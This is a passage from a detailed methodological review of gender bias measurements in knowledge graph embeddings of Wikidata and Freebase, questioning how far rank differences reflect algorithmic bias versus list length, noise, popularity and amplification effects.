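| South Africa | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Argentina | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| India | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brazil | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
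| Russia | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| United Kingdom | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| France | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| United States | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Kenya's high overlap comes entirely from the length of the lists. Its top-80 lists shared 66 male occupations and 62 female ones, against 64 expected by chance, and its top-50 lists overlapped slightly less than random lists would (0.30 against 0.33). In South Africa, the male lists also shared fewer occupations than expected by chance, 16 instead of 22. Arabia is a partial exception. Its male top-80 lists shared 41 occupations and its female ones 38, while random lists would share 32, so the TransE and ComplEx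 rankings do seem to agree a little there. But most of Arabia's 0.34 overlap comes from having only 200 occupations to choose from.

The zeros for the large countries have the same explanation. Two random top 20s from the American list would have nothing in common 81% of the time, and those from the German and British lists around 70% of the time. A top 20 is too short to detect modest agreement in lists of more than a thousand.

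The top 80 is more useful, and it shows a difference between female and male occupations that the study doesn't discuss. For female occupations, the overlap was above chance in twelve of the thirteen places, and about twice the chance value in the seven with the longest lists. The two algorithms agree to some extent on which occupations are most female, and relative to chance they agree more in the large countries than in Kenya or South Africa. For male occupations, the overlap was at or below chance in eleven places. These eleven results are not independent, because all the lists come from the same two embeddings and share many occupations.

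As Das and colleagues report, the two algorithms give very different lists. They take this to mean that each algorithm has a bias of its own, but the two male rankings would overlap just as little if both were mostly noise.

### Does ComplEx find country-specific occupations?

Das and colleagues found that TransE's top-ranked occupations are generic, such as sportsman, specialist and leader, while ComplEx's are particular to a place, such as sitarist for India, Islamic jurist for Arabia and bhikkhu (a Buddhist monk) for Japan. ComplEx's top 20 male occupations for the United States had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.15 with those of the other places, compared with 0.32 for TransE. The researchers read this as a sign that ComplEx picks up local nuances.

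But it can't have picked up local differences in gender bias, because an occupation's ComplEx score is the same in every country. Each country's list is the same worldwide ranking, minus the occupations that lack a man or a woman in that country. Sitarist presumably appears for India but not for Germany because Wikidata records sitarists of both sexes among Indians but not among Germans.

Lists that differ only by such omissions can look very dissimilar. Suppose Kenya's 100 occupations were a random selection from the 1,886 in the American list. About one of the American top 20 would appear in Kenya's list, and the two top 20s would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.03, although both lists are in the same order. Repeating the calculation for every other place gives an average similarity of 0.22 for the United States and 0.11 for Kenya. The published ComplEx averages are 0.15 (male) and 0.23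 (female) for the United States, and 0.05 and 0.06 for Kenya. So omissions alone can make the lists as dissimilar as the American ones are. Kenya's published averages are lower than the calculated 0.11, perhaps because ComplEx tends to put rare occupations at the top, and a country with few entries has few rare occupations.

The claim holds in a weaker sense, since ComplEx does seem to favour occupations that exist in few places. But this only describes which occupations come top of the worldwide ranking, and it would be the same if gender had nothing to do with the result. TransE gave the more uniform lists, even though it was the only one of the two that could have shown national differences in bias.

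The same problem affects the comparison of neighbouring countries. Under ComplEx, France and Germany, France and the United Kingdom, Germany and the United Kingdom, and Argentina and Brazil had the most similar male lists. Das and colleagues attribute this to geographical closeness, but the three European countries also have lists of similar length (1,272 occupations for France, 1,183 for Germany and 1,153 for the United Kingdom), and lists of similar length lose fewer of each other's top entries. Length isn't the whole explanation, because Argentina's list (420) is closer in length to India's (430) than to Brazil's (527), yet India came second, behind Brazil, in similarity to Argentina. Neighbours probably also have more occupations in common. Either way, the similarity comes from which occupations Wikidata records in each country.

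TransE's four most similar male pairs included the United Kingdom and the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and Russia and Japan. The researchers attributed the first two to shared culture and similar economies. That may explain those pairs, but it seems to fit Russia and Japan less well.

Some of the more striking examples come from places with so few occupations that being in the top 100 is no evidence of strong bias. The researchers looked through each place's top 100 for occupations unique to it, and they suggest that Wikipedia's community should review controversial ones such as witch in Kenya and terrorist in Arabia. Kenya has only 100 occupations, so witch would have been on both the male and the female list whatever its score. Arabia has 200, so half of them make the top 100. These entries may well deserve a review all the same.

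Das and colleagues also report that male-biased occupations vary more from place to place than female-biased ones. They pooled the top-50 lists of all thirteen places, calculated the share p of places in which each occupation appeared, and added up −p log p over the occupations. An occupation adds nothing if it is in every place's top 50, so the sum is larger when the lists have less in common. With TransE, the sum was 55.69 for male-biased occupations and 41.96 for female-biased ones. With ComplEx, the sums were 68.98 and 50.32.

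They suggest that Wikidata's editors may describe men's work in more specific terms than women's. The guess is reasonable and fits the examples, since the female lists repeat words like "activist" and "erudite", while the male ones include "vehicle operator". Under ComplEx, though, the difference can only mean that the occupations at the male end of the worldwide ranking exist in fewer of the thirteen places. The rule of one man and one woman could contribute to that, because in a database where most people are men, many rare occupations will have several men and one woman, but few will have several women and one man.

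The thesis also reports that "activist" is female-dominated in the Middle East and neutral in the Western world, as an example of a national difference. Such a difference could come from the counts or from TransE, but not from ComplEx.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have replicated the study independently. *Filling in the Blanks?*, the 2025 review of gaps in Wikidata's content, lists it in its references. Das and Soni, from the same research group, cite it for the claim that bias in a knowledge graph can change further during training because of the algorithm's characteristics. They treat this as established and instead study how accurately a classifier predicts men's and women's occupations.

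Their design fixes one weakness of the earlier study. They trained a separate embedding for each of 21 places, so the vectors for Nigeria, say, come only from Nigerian data. They also used four algorithms: TransE, DistMult, and the newer CompGCN and GeKC. Before training, they removed the occupation triples of half the people in each occupation, and then tested whether the classifier could recover them. But they never ranked the occupations by their counts in the data, so we can't tell from their results whether embeddings change the order.

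List length may have affected this study too. Das and Soni labelled each occupation male-biased, female-biased or neutral according to the classifier's errors, counted the labels for each place, and grouped places with similar counts. With all four algorithms, the groups roughly matched the division between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South, which surprised the researchers because the algorithms work so differently. But a place with more recorded occupations has higher counts whatever the algorithm, and in the 2023 data the United States had nearly nineteen times as many occupations as Kenya. Unless the grouping method corrected for the totals, part of the division could reflect how thoroughly Wikidata covers each country. List length can't explain every case, since TransE put Argentina with the North and Brazil with the South, although Brazil had the longer list in 2023.

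## Why the rankings can differ without any bias from the algorithm

An embedding can rank occupations differently from the data even if the algorithm has no bias towards either sex. The two bias scores may measure different things, and random variation in training may change the ranking. An occupation's rank also depends on how many facts the graph contains about it, and on facts unrelated to gender. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of changes, so researchers can test them separately.

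### Two scores that measure different things

Das and colleagues ranked the data by a difference of shares, while the top of a nudge ranking looks more like a ranking by ratio. To find out how much this mismatch matters, one can leave the embedding out and apply rank deviation to two rankings of the same counts. In the invented dataset of five occupations, footballer and politician come first and second by difference, but third and fifth by ratio. With K = 2, the deviation is

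[(1/1 − 1/3) + (1/2 − 1/5)] / 2 = 0.48

The random baseline is 0.29 and the highest possible value is 0.525, so two correct descriptions of the same people agree less than unrelated rankings usually do. With K = 5 the deviation is 0, as it always is when K covers the whole list.

The same control would be easy to run on Wikidata. One would rank each country's occupations by difference and by ratio, then calculate the deviation between the two lists for K = 20. If the deviation were about 0.13, the average in the Wikidata study, the choice of score alone could produce a result of that size. Comparing the embedding's ranking directly with the ratio ranking would then show whether the deviation shrinks.

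The rankings would probably still differ if the bias in the data were measured another way. When Fisher and colleagues nudged people's vectors from Muslim towards Catholic, editor scored 0.261 and archbishop 0.226. Wikidata had 117 Catholic editors and 18 Muslim ones, but 544 Catholic archbishops and one Muslim archbishop. Archbishop is the more Catholic occupation by both difference and ratio, regardless of how many Catholics and Muslims there are in total, so something else must have put editor ahead.

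Scores can also differ when they come from the same vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, applied three scoring rules to the same word embeddings. One rule compares a word's cosine similarity to a male word and a female word, and another projects the word onto the difference between those two vectors. The third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. The correlations between the rules ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, but most words had low consistency on a stricter measure of agreement. Some of the difference between data and embedding could therefore come from the researcher's choice of embedding score.

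### Occupations chosen for being extreme

The 20 occupations that rank highest in the data will, on average, have less extreme scores on any second measure that agrees imperfectly with the data. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The table shows the size of this effect for 1,000 occupations, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve and no algorithm pushes any occupation up or down. The averages are in standard deviations above the mean, and the last two columns are approximate.

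| Correlation between scores | Top 20's average on the data score | Their average on the second score | Number still in the top 20 | Rank deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.42 | 1.94 | 8 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 1.21 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 2.42 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.17 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.8 if each is the occupation's underlying bias plus its own random error, with a quarter of the bias's variance. If the error has the same variance as the bias, the correlation is 0.5. The deviation is then about 0.13, the same as the average in the Wikidata study, even though neither score is systematically too high or too low for any occupation.

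Real data scores, however, don't follow a bell curve. A few occupations, such as footballer and politician, lead by wide margins, so it would take a larger error in the second score to move them from the top. The table may therefore overstate the effect for Wikidata.

To control for errors in the data score, one can split the people into two random halves, pick the top 20 occupations from the first half's counts, and look them up in both the second half's counts and an embedding trained on the second half. The drop between the two sets of counts comes from selection and from chance differences between the halves. Only a further drop in the embedding needs another explanation. For a country with hundreds of thousands of people, the first drop would probably be small in a ranking by difference. It would be larger in a ranking by ratio, where moving one woman between halves can double or halve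 an occupation's score.

### Noise from retraining

Because training involves chance, the same algorithm produces a different embedding each time it runs. Das and colleagues ran each algorithm only once, so their results don't show which occupations would keep the same rank in another run.

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, measured how much the random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random choices, matters for seven knowledge graph embedding algorithms. They trained each algorithm five times on subsets of Freebase, Wikidata and WordNet. The usual accuracy score, mean reciprocal rank, hardly changed. For TransE on the Freebase subset, it was 0.315, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

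The individual predictions changed far more. Two runs of RotatE shared on average only 4.3 of their ten highest-ranked answers on the Freebase subset, and only 2.3 on the WordNet subset. For most algorithms and graphs, two runs gave different top answers to about 40% of the questions. Distances between the vectors changed too. From one run of DistMult to another, an entity kept on average only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours. TransE was much steadier, and two runs shared nearly eight of their ten highest-ranked answers.

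The researchers then varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the corrupted triples, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. Each source alone caused about as much instability as all of them together. Using a different graphics card with the same seed had a similar effect, so publishing the seed doesn't guarantee that others will get the same ranking.

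These results concern predictions, and a bias ranking could be more or less stable than the predictions are. The vectors for male and female are fitted to a huge number of triples, which should keep them fairly steady relative to the rest of the graph. But the ranking covers hundreds of occupations whose scores may be very close together, so small changes could reorder them.

Comparing TransE with ComplEx suggests that noise doesn't fully explain the Wikidata results. If it did, TransE, the steadier algorithm, should have matched the data better. Instead, its male rankings deviated slightly more on average (0.15 against 0.13), and the female averages were almost the same. This is weak evidence, since Méroué and colleagues used 500 corrupted triples for every true one, far more than Das and colleagues did.

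#### Poor fit

An algorithm may also fail to fit some facts however often it is run. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, trained most of their twelve link predictors 20 times each. For every test question, they took the best rank that any run gave to the correct answer. This "oracle" did much better than a single run, so different runs of one algorithm get different questions right. But the improvement soon levelled off as they added runs, and there were some questions that no run of any algorithm got right.

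If the facts about an occupation belong to such a badly fitted group, the occupation may be misplaced in all the embeddings, and averaging over runs won't correct that. This is a fault of the algorithm, but it doesn't necessarily favour men or women. One can test for it by checking whether the occupations that moved furthest in the rankings are also those whose members the embedding predicts worst.

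Poor fit and noise can occur together. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, the worst settings for each algorithm tended to be the least stable, although the best settings were not consistently more stable than average ones. Instability is therefore likely to be worst for poorly fitted embeddings, such as the DistMult embedding in the Wikidata study.

#### Evidence from networks and words

Embeddings of ordinary networks, which have only one kind of link, show a similar pattern. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained over 150,000 embeddings with five algorithms and vectors of 4 to 4,096 numbers. Longer vectors generally made node2vec and ASNE more stable. For GraphSAGE and VERSE, stability often peaked at a medium length or declined as vectors got longer. The most stable length was often not the most accurate,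 so a researcher who tunes an embedding for accuracy may get a less stable ranking.

*The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) found that overall node classification accuracy stayed the same between runs, while the classification of individual nodes could change considerably. *On the Surprising Behaviour of node2vec* (2022) recommends repeating runs and advises against drawing conclusions about a graph from a single embedding.

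Gender bias scores in word embeddings seem steadier. Du, Fang and Nguyen trained 32 embeddings with different seeds for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ much more between words than between runs. It was above 0.6 for most of their 23 pairs of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", so the differences in bias between words mostly remained after retraining. However, *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a review of bias measurement, reports that gender bias scores for the language model BERT varied a lot between seeds. The results for word embeddings may not carry over to knowledge graphs either.

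#### Comparing runs with each other

Researchers can control for retraining noise by training several embeddings and comparing their bias rankings with each other and with the ranking from the data. If noise alone explained the differences, two runs would differ more from each other than from the data, because both runs contain noise. If the runs agree closely with each other but not with the data, something other than retraining noise must be causing the difference.

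One can also estimate how much of the disagreement comes from noise. Let c be the correlation between the data scores and the scores from one run, and R the correlation between the scores from two runs. If the noise in different runs is independent, the correlation between the data and a noise-free embedding would be

c / √R

which statisticians call the correction for attenuation. For example, if c is 0.5 and R is 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Noise would then account for some of the disagreement, but most of it would remain. Noise could account for all of it only if R were as low as 0.25.

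### Common and rare occupations

An entity with many facts gives the algorithm more to learn from. *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution in Open-World Link Prediction* (2025) found that entities with many links appeared more often in training, got better vectors, and were easier to predict. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research.

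Average accuracy can hide poor performance on entities with few links. In *BioBLP* (2023), a model that learns from written descriptions of diseases did better than RotatE on diseases with up to about 20 links. The usual average over all triples did not reveal this because well-connected entities account for most of the triples. The accuracy figures in the Wikidata study are also averages over all triples, so they don't show how well the embeddings represent rare occupations.

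A rough calculation suggests that the embeddings represent the rarest occupations badly. Das and colleagues' graph has about ten triples per entity, and TransE's training used ten corrupted triples for each true one. If the software chose replacements uniformly at random from all entities, each entity was a replacement about 100 times in every pass through the graph. An occupation with one man and one woman may have appeared in only two true triples. Corrupted triples that already score badly have little effect, but such an occupation's position must still depend heavily on chance.

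Chance can then fill the top of the ranking with rare occupations. Suppose that 900 rare occupations and 100 common ones have no gender bias, and that noise gives scores a standard deviation of 2 for the rare ones and 1 for the common ones. About 60 of the rare occupations would score above 3, and probably none of the common ones would. Consistent with this, Du, Fang and Nguyen found that a larger proportion of words had unreliable scores in the full vocabulary than among the 10,000 most frequent words. But in the networks that Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues studied, the instability of a node's vector did not depend on how central the node was.

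#### When popularity cancels out

Popularity could also have a systematic effect. *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) describes a model that adds a separate popularity term for each entity to the score. On a biomedical graph, the part of the score from these terms had a correlation of 0.69 with the entities' number of links, while the rest had almost none (−0.05). Users can turn the popularity terms down when they make predictions.

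The nudge score would cancel a separate term for an occupation's popularity, because making a person's vector more male changes the match between person and occupation but not the popularity term. But TransE, DistMult and ComplEx have no such term, so any effect of popularity has to be in the vectors. With a dot product, doubling the length of an occupation's vector doubles its nudge score. If the number of facts about an occupation affects the length of its vector, that number can change the bias ranking even when the ratio of men to women is the same.

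Algorithms differ in whether they favour well-connected nodes. Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, found that node2vec predicted links better for nodes with few connections in a co-authorship network of astrophysicists. They attribute this to node2vec's sampling method, which takes the same number of random walks from every node and so covers a larger share of a small neighbourhood than of a large one. Knowledge graph embeddings showed the opposite trend. Sinha, Cazabet and Vaudaine (2018), in *Systematic Biases in Link Prediction*, found that simple formulas such as counting shared neighbours predicted too many links to the best-connected tenth of nodes, but most embedding methods had no clear tendency.

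A model can also learn to give a very common answer by default. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, give the example of film budgets in a Freebase subset, where the currency was the US dollar in 1,164 of 1,210 training facts. The models they tested were right whenever the answer was dollars and never otherwise. Removing the test questions that such patterns made easy reduced the share of correct first guesses from 27% to 21% for ComplEx and from 22% to 15% for TransE.

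A popularity effect does come from the algorithm, but it isn't a preference for one sex. It also resembles the mismatch between difference and ratio, because both predict that common occupations will fall in the embedding's ranking. To separate them, one can rank the data by ratio and then check whether the remaining changes in position depend on the number of people in each occupation. One can also compare only occupations of similar size.

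### Other facts about the same people

A data bias score uses only gender and occupation, while an embedding is trained to fit all the facts in the graph. Suppose two occupations each have 60 men and 40 women, but everyone in the first has played for a football club, and nearly all the other players at those clubs are men. The club facts pull the vectors of people in the first occupation towards those of other footballers, and the occupation's vector moves with them. The first occupation may therefore look more male than the second in the embedding, although their gender counts are identical.

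Du and colleagues developed a way to trace bias to individual triples in TransE, using their measure of how well the embedding fits an occupation's men and women. Retraining without each triple in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of removing it with influence functions, a method from statistics. In outline,

change in bias ≈ (1/|G|) × response × (1/stiffness) × pull

where |G| is the number of triples in the graph. The pull is the force that the triple exerts on a vector during training, the stiffness is the vector's resistance to being moved, and the response is the effect of moving the vector on the bias measure. For an entity with N facts in a graph of |E| entities, the stiffness is roughly N − 2|G|/|E|. They added a small constant because this number can be zero or negative. In Das and colleagues' graph, 2|G|/|E| would be about 20, so the estimate would be unreliable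 for occupations with about 20 facts or fewer. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by including only occupations with at least 400 people.

Most of the influential triples were about occupations. For singer, occupation triples made up 74% of the top 1% of triples whose removal would make the score more male, and 78% of the top 1% whose removal would make it more female. As expected, triples about women mostly pushed an occupation towards female and triples about men towards male. Triples about people with many recorded facts had almost no influence, probably because many other facts also determine those people's vectors.

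To check the estimates, the researchers removed between 500 and 5,000 of the most influential triples for an occupation and retrained the embedding from scratch. The actual changes in bias correlated with the estimated changes at more than 0.95 for every occupation. Removing the same number of random triples hardly changed the bias, which suggests that retraining noise was small for this measure, at least for common occupations. However, the researchers fixed the random seed, so the experiment doesn't test how much a new seed would change the scores.

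About a quarter of the most influential triples for singer were not occupation triples, so other facts seem to matter. The true proportion could be higher, because the approximation gives zero influence to any triple more than two links away from the occupation. Animator leaned female despite having far more men, which was one reason for developing the method, but the published examples don't include the triples behind its score.

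In another experiment, they halved the gap between the numbers of men and women in an occupation by adding invented people to the graph, each with only a gender and an occupation. The bias score fell by 90% for physicist and 41% for architect, but by only 7% for nurse. Freebase had 36 male nurses and 466 female ones, so the method would add 215 men, leaving about two women for every man instead of thirteen. The score clearly depends on more than the counts of men and women.

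#### The data's bias or the algorithm's?

Arduini and colleagues report that an embedding still captured people's gender after they removed the gender triples from the graph, so other facts in the graph must have indicated it. One could argue that this bias belongs to the data, since the algorithm had no other source of information. On this view, the count of men and women in each occupation is an incomplete measure of the data's bias, and the embedding's ranking may differ from one based on those counts because the embedding used more of the data.

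The opposing argument is that the data already record how many bankers are men. If the embedding gives a different answer because bankers went to certain schools, the algorithm has replaced a recorded fact with an inference. Different algorithms also make different inferences from the same graph, as TransE and ComplEx seem to do.

Both arguments are partly right. The pattern that links schools to gender comes from the data, but the algorithm determines how much weight it gets. A ranking that changed for this reason is evidence that the algorithm altered the bias in the data, though it would be misleading to say that the algorithm added a bias with no basis in the data.

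Researchers can measure how much these other facts contribute to the difference by keeping everyone's gender and occupation, shuffling birthplaces, schools and other facts among people, and retraining the embedding. If its ranking then moves closer to the data's, the original facts caused some of the difference. Shuffling one type of fact at a time would show which type mattered most.

### A design that isolates the algorithm

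Synthetic data offer the clearest test, because the researcher decides how biased each occupation is. To separate bias from popularity, the graph should have common and rare occupations at every level of bias. For example, it could have equal numbers of men and women overall, occupations of 12, 120, 1,200 and 12,000 people, and men-to-women ratios of 5, 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/5. Ten occupations for each combination of size and ratio would make 200 in total. In one version, birthplaces and schools would be unrelated to gender, and in another they would differ between men and women. Comparing the two versions would measure how those differences affect the rankings.

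The researcher should then measure bias in the same way in the data and in the embeddings. One way is to convert the embedding's scores for each person into probabilities for the 200 occupations, and check on held-out people that these probabilities are realistic. Averaging the probabilities separately for men and women gives two predicted shares for each occupation, which the researcher can compare by difference or ratio, as in the data. Averaging probabilities is better than counting each person's top prediction, because a count gives a narrow lead the same weight as a certain prediction.

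Both the graph generation and the embedding training need to be repeated. For their synthetic networks, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier generated ten graphs for each setting and trained ten embeddings on each graph, which separates random variation in the graph from random variation in training. The same scheme would give 100 measurements of how far each occupation moves, but they would not be independent, because embeddings of the same graph share its random variation. It is safer to average the ten runs for each graph and treat the ten averages as the observations. If an occupation rises by six places on average and the graph averages have a standard deviation of five, the standard error is 5/√10 ≈ 1.6 places, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

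The last part is a shuffled control, similar in purpose to other researchers' tests on shuffled text and on data with balanced numbers of men and women. It involves randomly reassigning the gender labels, leaving all other facts unchanged and retraining. Occupations then have no gender bias in the data except small chance differences that vary between shuffles. If the same occupations still come out as male across many shuffles, the algorithm is producing the association.

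Researchers could apply much of this design to Wikidata too, because neither the repeated runs nor the shuffled labels require knowing the true bias. This would mainly require training a few dozen more embeddings on a graph of 22 million triples.

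## Do predictions exaggerate the data? Tests on knowledge graphs

Comparing an embedding's predictions with the data tests for amplification directly, which comparing rankings does not. An embedding's bias score and a headcount have no common unit, but predicted people can be counted just like people in the data. For example, one can use an embedding to predict which people are most likely to be bankers, then compare women's share of the predicted bankers with their share of the bankers in the data. If women are 4% of the recorded bankers and 1% of the predicted ones, the predictions exaggerate the male bias by three percentage points.

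### A common scale

The method comes from research on image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to recognise what people in photographs were doing and whether they were men or women. For each activity and group, they calculated

amplification = group's share in the predictions − group's share in the training data

Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the model's predictions for new ones, so the amplification was 0.18. The average amplification over 212 activities was 0.050, measured in each activity for the group with more than half of the training examples.

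Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this way of choosing the group fails when one group dominates the data. One collection of photographs had about 2.5 times as many men as women, but men were only 56% of the people pictured with an oven, so women appeared with ovens more often than their share of the collection would predict. The measure treated ovens as male because most of the people pictured with them were men. When the model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, the measure therefore recorded a fall in bias. Wang and Russakovsky instead compare a group's share of the people pictured with each object to its share of the whole dataset.

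They also separate two errors that the older measure mixes: predicting the wrong object because of the person's gender, and predicting the wrong gender because of the object. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Yet the model predicted keyboards too rarely for men, so the rise came from its gender predictions. Knowledge graphs mostly avoid this problem because they record people's gender, and the embedding predicts only the occupation.

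Later versions of the measure address other weaknesses. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) compares predictions with the true counts in the test data and limits the influence of noise from small groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, subtracts the gap between two groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. For occupations, this would be the change in the data bias score, since that score is also a gap between two groups' shares. Bias changes remain difficult to measure when the data are balanced. *DPA* (2024) found that no earlier measure could detect both increases and decreases in a balanced dataset while separating the two kinds of error.

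### Why short lists exaggerate

Even a model that has learned the data's bias correctly can exaggerate it in a short list. Suppose a graph has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, 2,000 of these people are lawyers, and 60% of the lawyers are men. A model gives everyone a score for being a lawyer. The scores of each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the men's average is 0.3 higher than the women's.

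| People in the list | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Top 2,000 | 60% |
| Top 340 | 66% |
| Top 24 | 72% |

The longest list has as many people as there are lawyers, and it has the same gender split as the data. The shorter lists come from the far end of the curves, where a small difference between the average scores of men and women greatly changes how many of each make the list. If the model had no information except gender, every man would score higher than every woman and the top 24 would all be men.

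*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports the same effect in AI models that make decisions about people, where a cut-off magnifies a small but consistent preference. A cut-off also explains most of the amplification in one of the image tests. The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, although 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the predicted and actual totals matched, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

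For occupations, the equivalent correction is to make each list as long as the number of people who have the occupation. The exaggeration in short lists still matters if software shows only the top ten. But it comes from how the software uses the scores, and doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors contain a stronger bias than the data.

### Amplification in Bourli's thesis

Bourli tested for transfer before testing for amplification. On FB13, a small subset of Freebase with 13 relations, she compared data bias with the projection score for religion, nationality and ethnicity. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.17 to 0.77 for TransE and from 0.48 to 0.82 for TransH. That is good evidence of transfer, whereas TransE's correlations for gender on Wikidata were near zero. But a correlation can't show amplification, because it stays the same if every score doubles.

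She therefore looked at predictions for the five occupations most biased toward men and the five most biased toward women. For each occupation, she took the K people with the highest scores and subtracted the expected share of men or women from the predicted share. The expected share was the share among people recorded with that occupation, so it depended on headcounts, unlike her data bias score. The table gives the averages for Wikidata in percentage points. Positive values mean more men than expected in the male occupations, or more women than expected in the female ones.

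| Algorithm and occupations | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, male | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| TransE, female | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TransH, male | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| TransH, female | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The largest value, 16.0, amounts to eight extra women among 50 predictions. If one drew ten people at random from each of the five occupations, the average share would have a standard deviation of up to 7 points, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. With K = 100, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 points, and the excess of women almost disappears. Chance variation in short lists would produce this pattern. TransE's excess of men is larger for K = 100 than for K = 10, so it doesn't fit the pattern and could be a real but small amplification.

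The clearest case of exaggeration in the thesis involves nationality, not gender. On FB13, the share of British people in TransH's predictions for the most British occupations, such as engineer and mathematician, was 44 points higher than expected for K = 5 and 28 points higher for K = 10. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. For the most Catholic occupations, however, TransH predicted fewer Catholics than expected at every list length.

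Across all groups, algorithms and list lengths, 31 of the 52 averages are positive, 12 are zero and 9 are negative. Some of the zeros were unavoidable. For example, everyone recorded in the occupations with the highest share of African Americans was African American, so the predicted share could not be higher. Bourli's conclusion that the embeddings amplify bias "in many cases" is fair. Kraft and Usbeck go further in their survey, writing that her earlier paper with Pitoura showed that statistical modelling amplified bias. The thesis supports this for some groups and list lengths, but not in general.

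#### The effect of popularity

Bourli also concluded that popular occupations are the most biased in the embeddings. Part of the evidence comes from her synthetic graphs, in which 80% of the people in a typical male occupation were men and 80% of those in a typical female occupation were women. Some of these graphs had equal numbers of men and women. In those, when she ranked occupations by difference of shares, which favours common occupations, TransE amplified bias in a larger proportion of the top five than of the top 50.

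The synthetic graphs contained only genders and occupations. If a person's occupation was missing, the embedding could predict it only from gender, which should encourage exaggeration. In Wikidata, the embedding could also use birthplaces, employers and prizes.

The other evidence is that projection scores on FB13 mostly rose with an occupation's popularity. For TransH, the correlations were between 0.46 and 0.73, except for British occupations, where it was only 0.02. Yet British occupations had by far the largest amplification, so a correlation between popularity and projection scores is not enough to show that popularity causes predictions to exaggerate.

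Popularity could also matter because people with many recorded facts may be easier to place near their occupation. Algorithms seem to differ in how much this affects them. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) compares predictions across four levels of popularity. In its case study, ComplEx ranked the correct answer 2nd, 2nd, 9th and 9th as popularity fell, while the predictions of another model, TuckER, got much worse. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) proposes giving popular entities less weight when measuring accuracy. Neither paper measures gender bias, but such weighting would help to check whether an excess of men in the predictions comes from an excess of well-documented people.

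### Radstok and colleagues: blaming the data

Radstok and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the data and that experts should correct it there instead of altering the algorithms. They trained TransE and DistMult on Wikidata12k, a small part of Wikidata with 4,905 men and 717 women. For each of the five most common occupations, they used the models to find the 100 people most likely to hold it.

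They then added about 2,900 women from the full Wikidata and retrained the algorithms. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, but came close only for footballers and actors. The table gives the percentage of women in the data and in each algorithm's predictions.

| Occupation | Original data | TransE | DistMult | "Balanced" data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
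| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Footballer | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

(The paper's introduction gives 12.4% women for TransE's politicians, which conflicts with the 20.0% in its results.)

On the original graph, there is little sign that either algorithm exaggerates the shortage of women. For politicians, writers, footballers and physicists, both predicted a slightly higher share of women than the data contained. The gap is larger in the paper's totals, at 9.0% women in the data and 22.1% in TransE's predictions, but most of it comes from the mix of occupations. The data total consists mostly of footballers, while the predictions contain about 100 people from each occupation. If each occupation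 counts equally in the data too, the women's share there is 19.6%.

The balanced graph supports part of the argument, because adding women to the data greatly increased their share of the predictions. But the predictions also moved further from the data. TransE's average error rose from 2.6 points in the original graph to 24.6 in the balanced one, and DistMult's rose from 3.4 to 15.9.

#### Is it variance?

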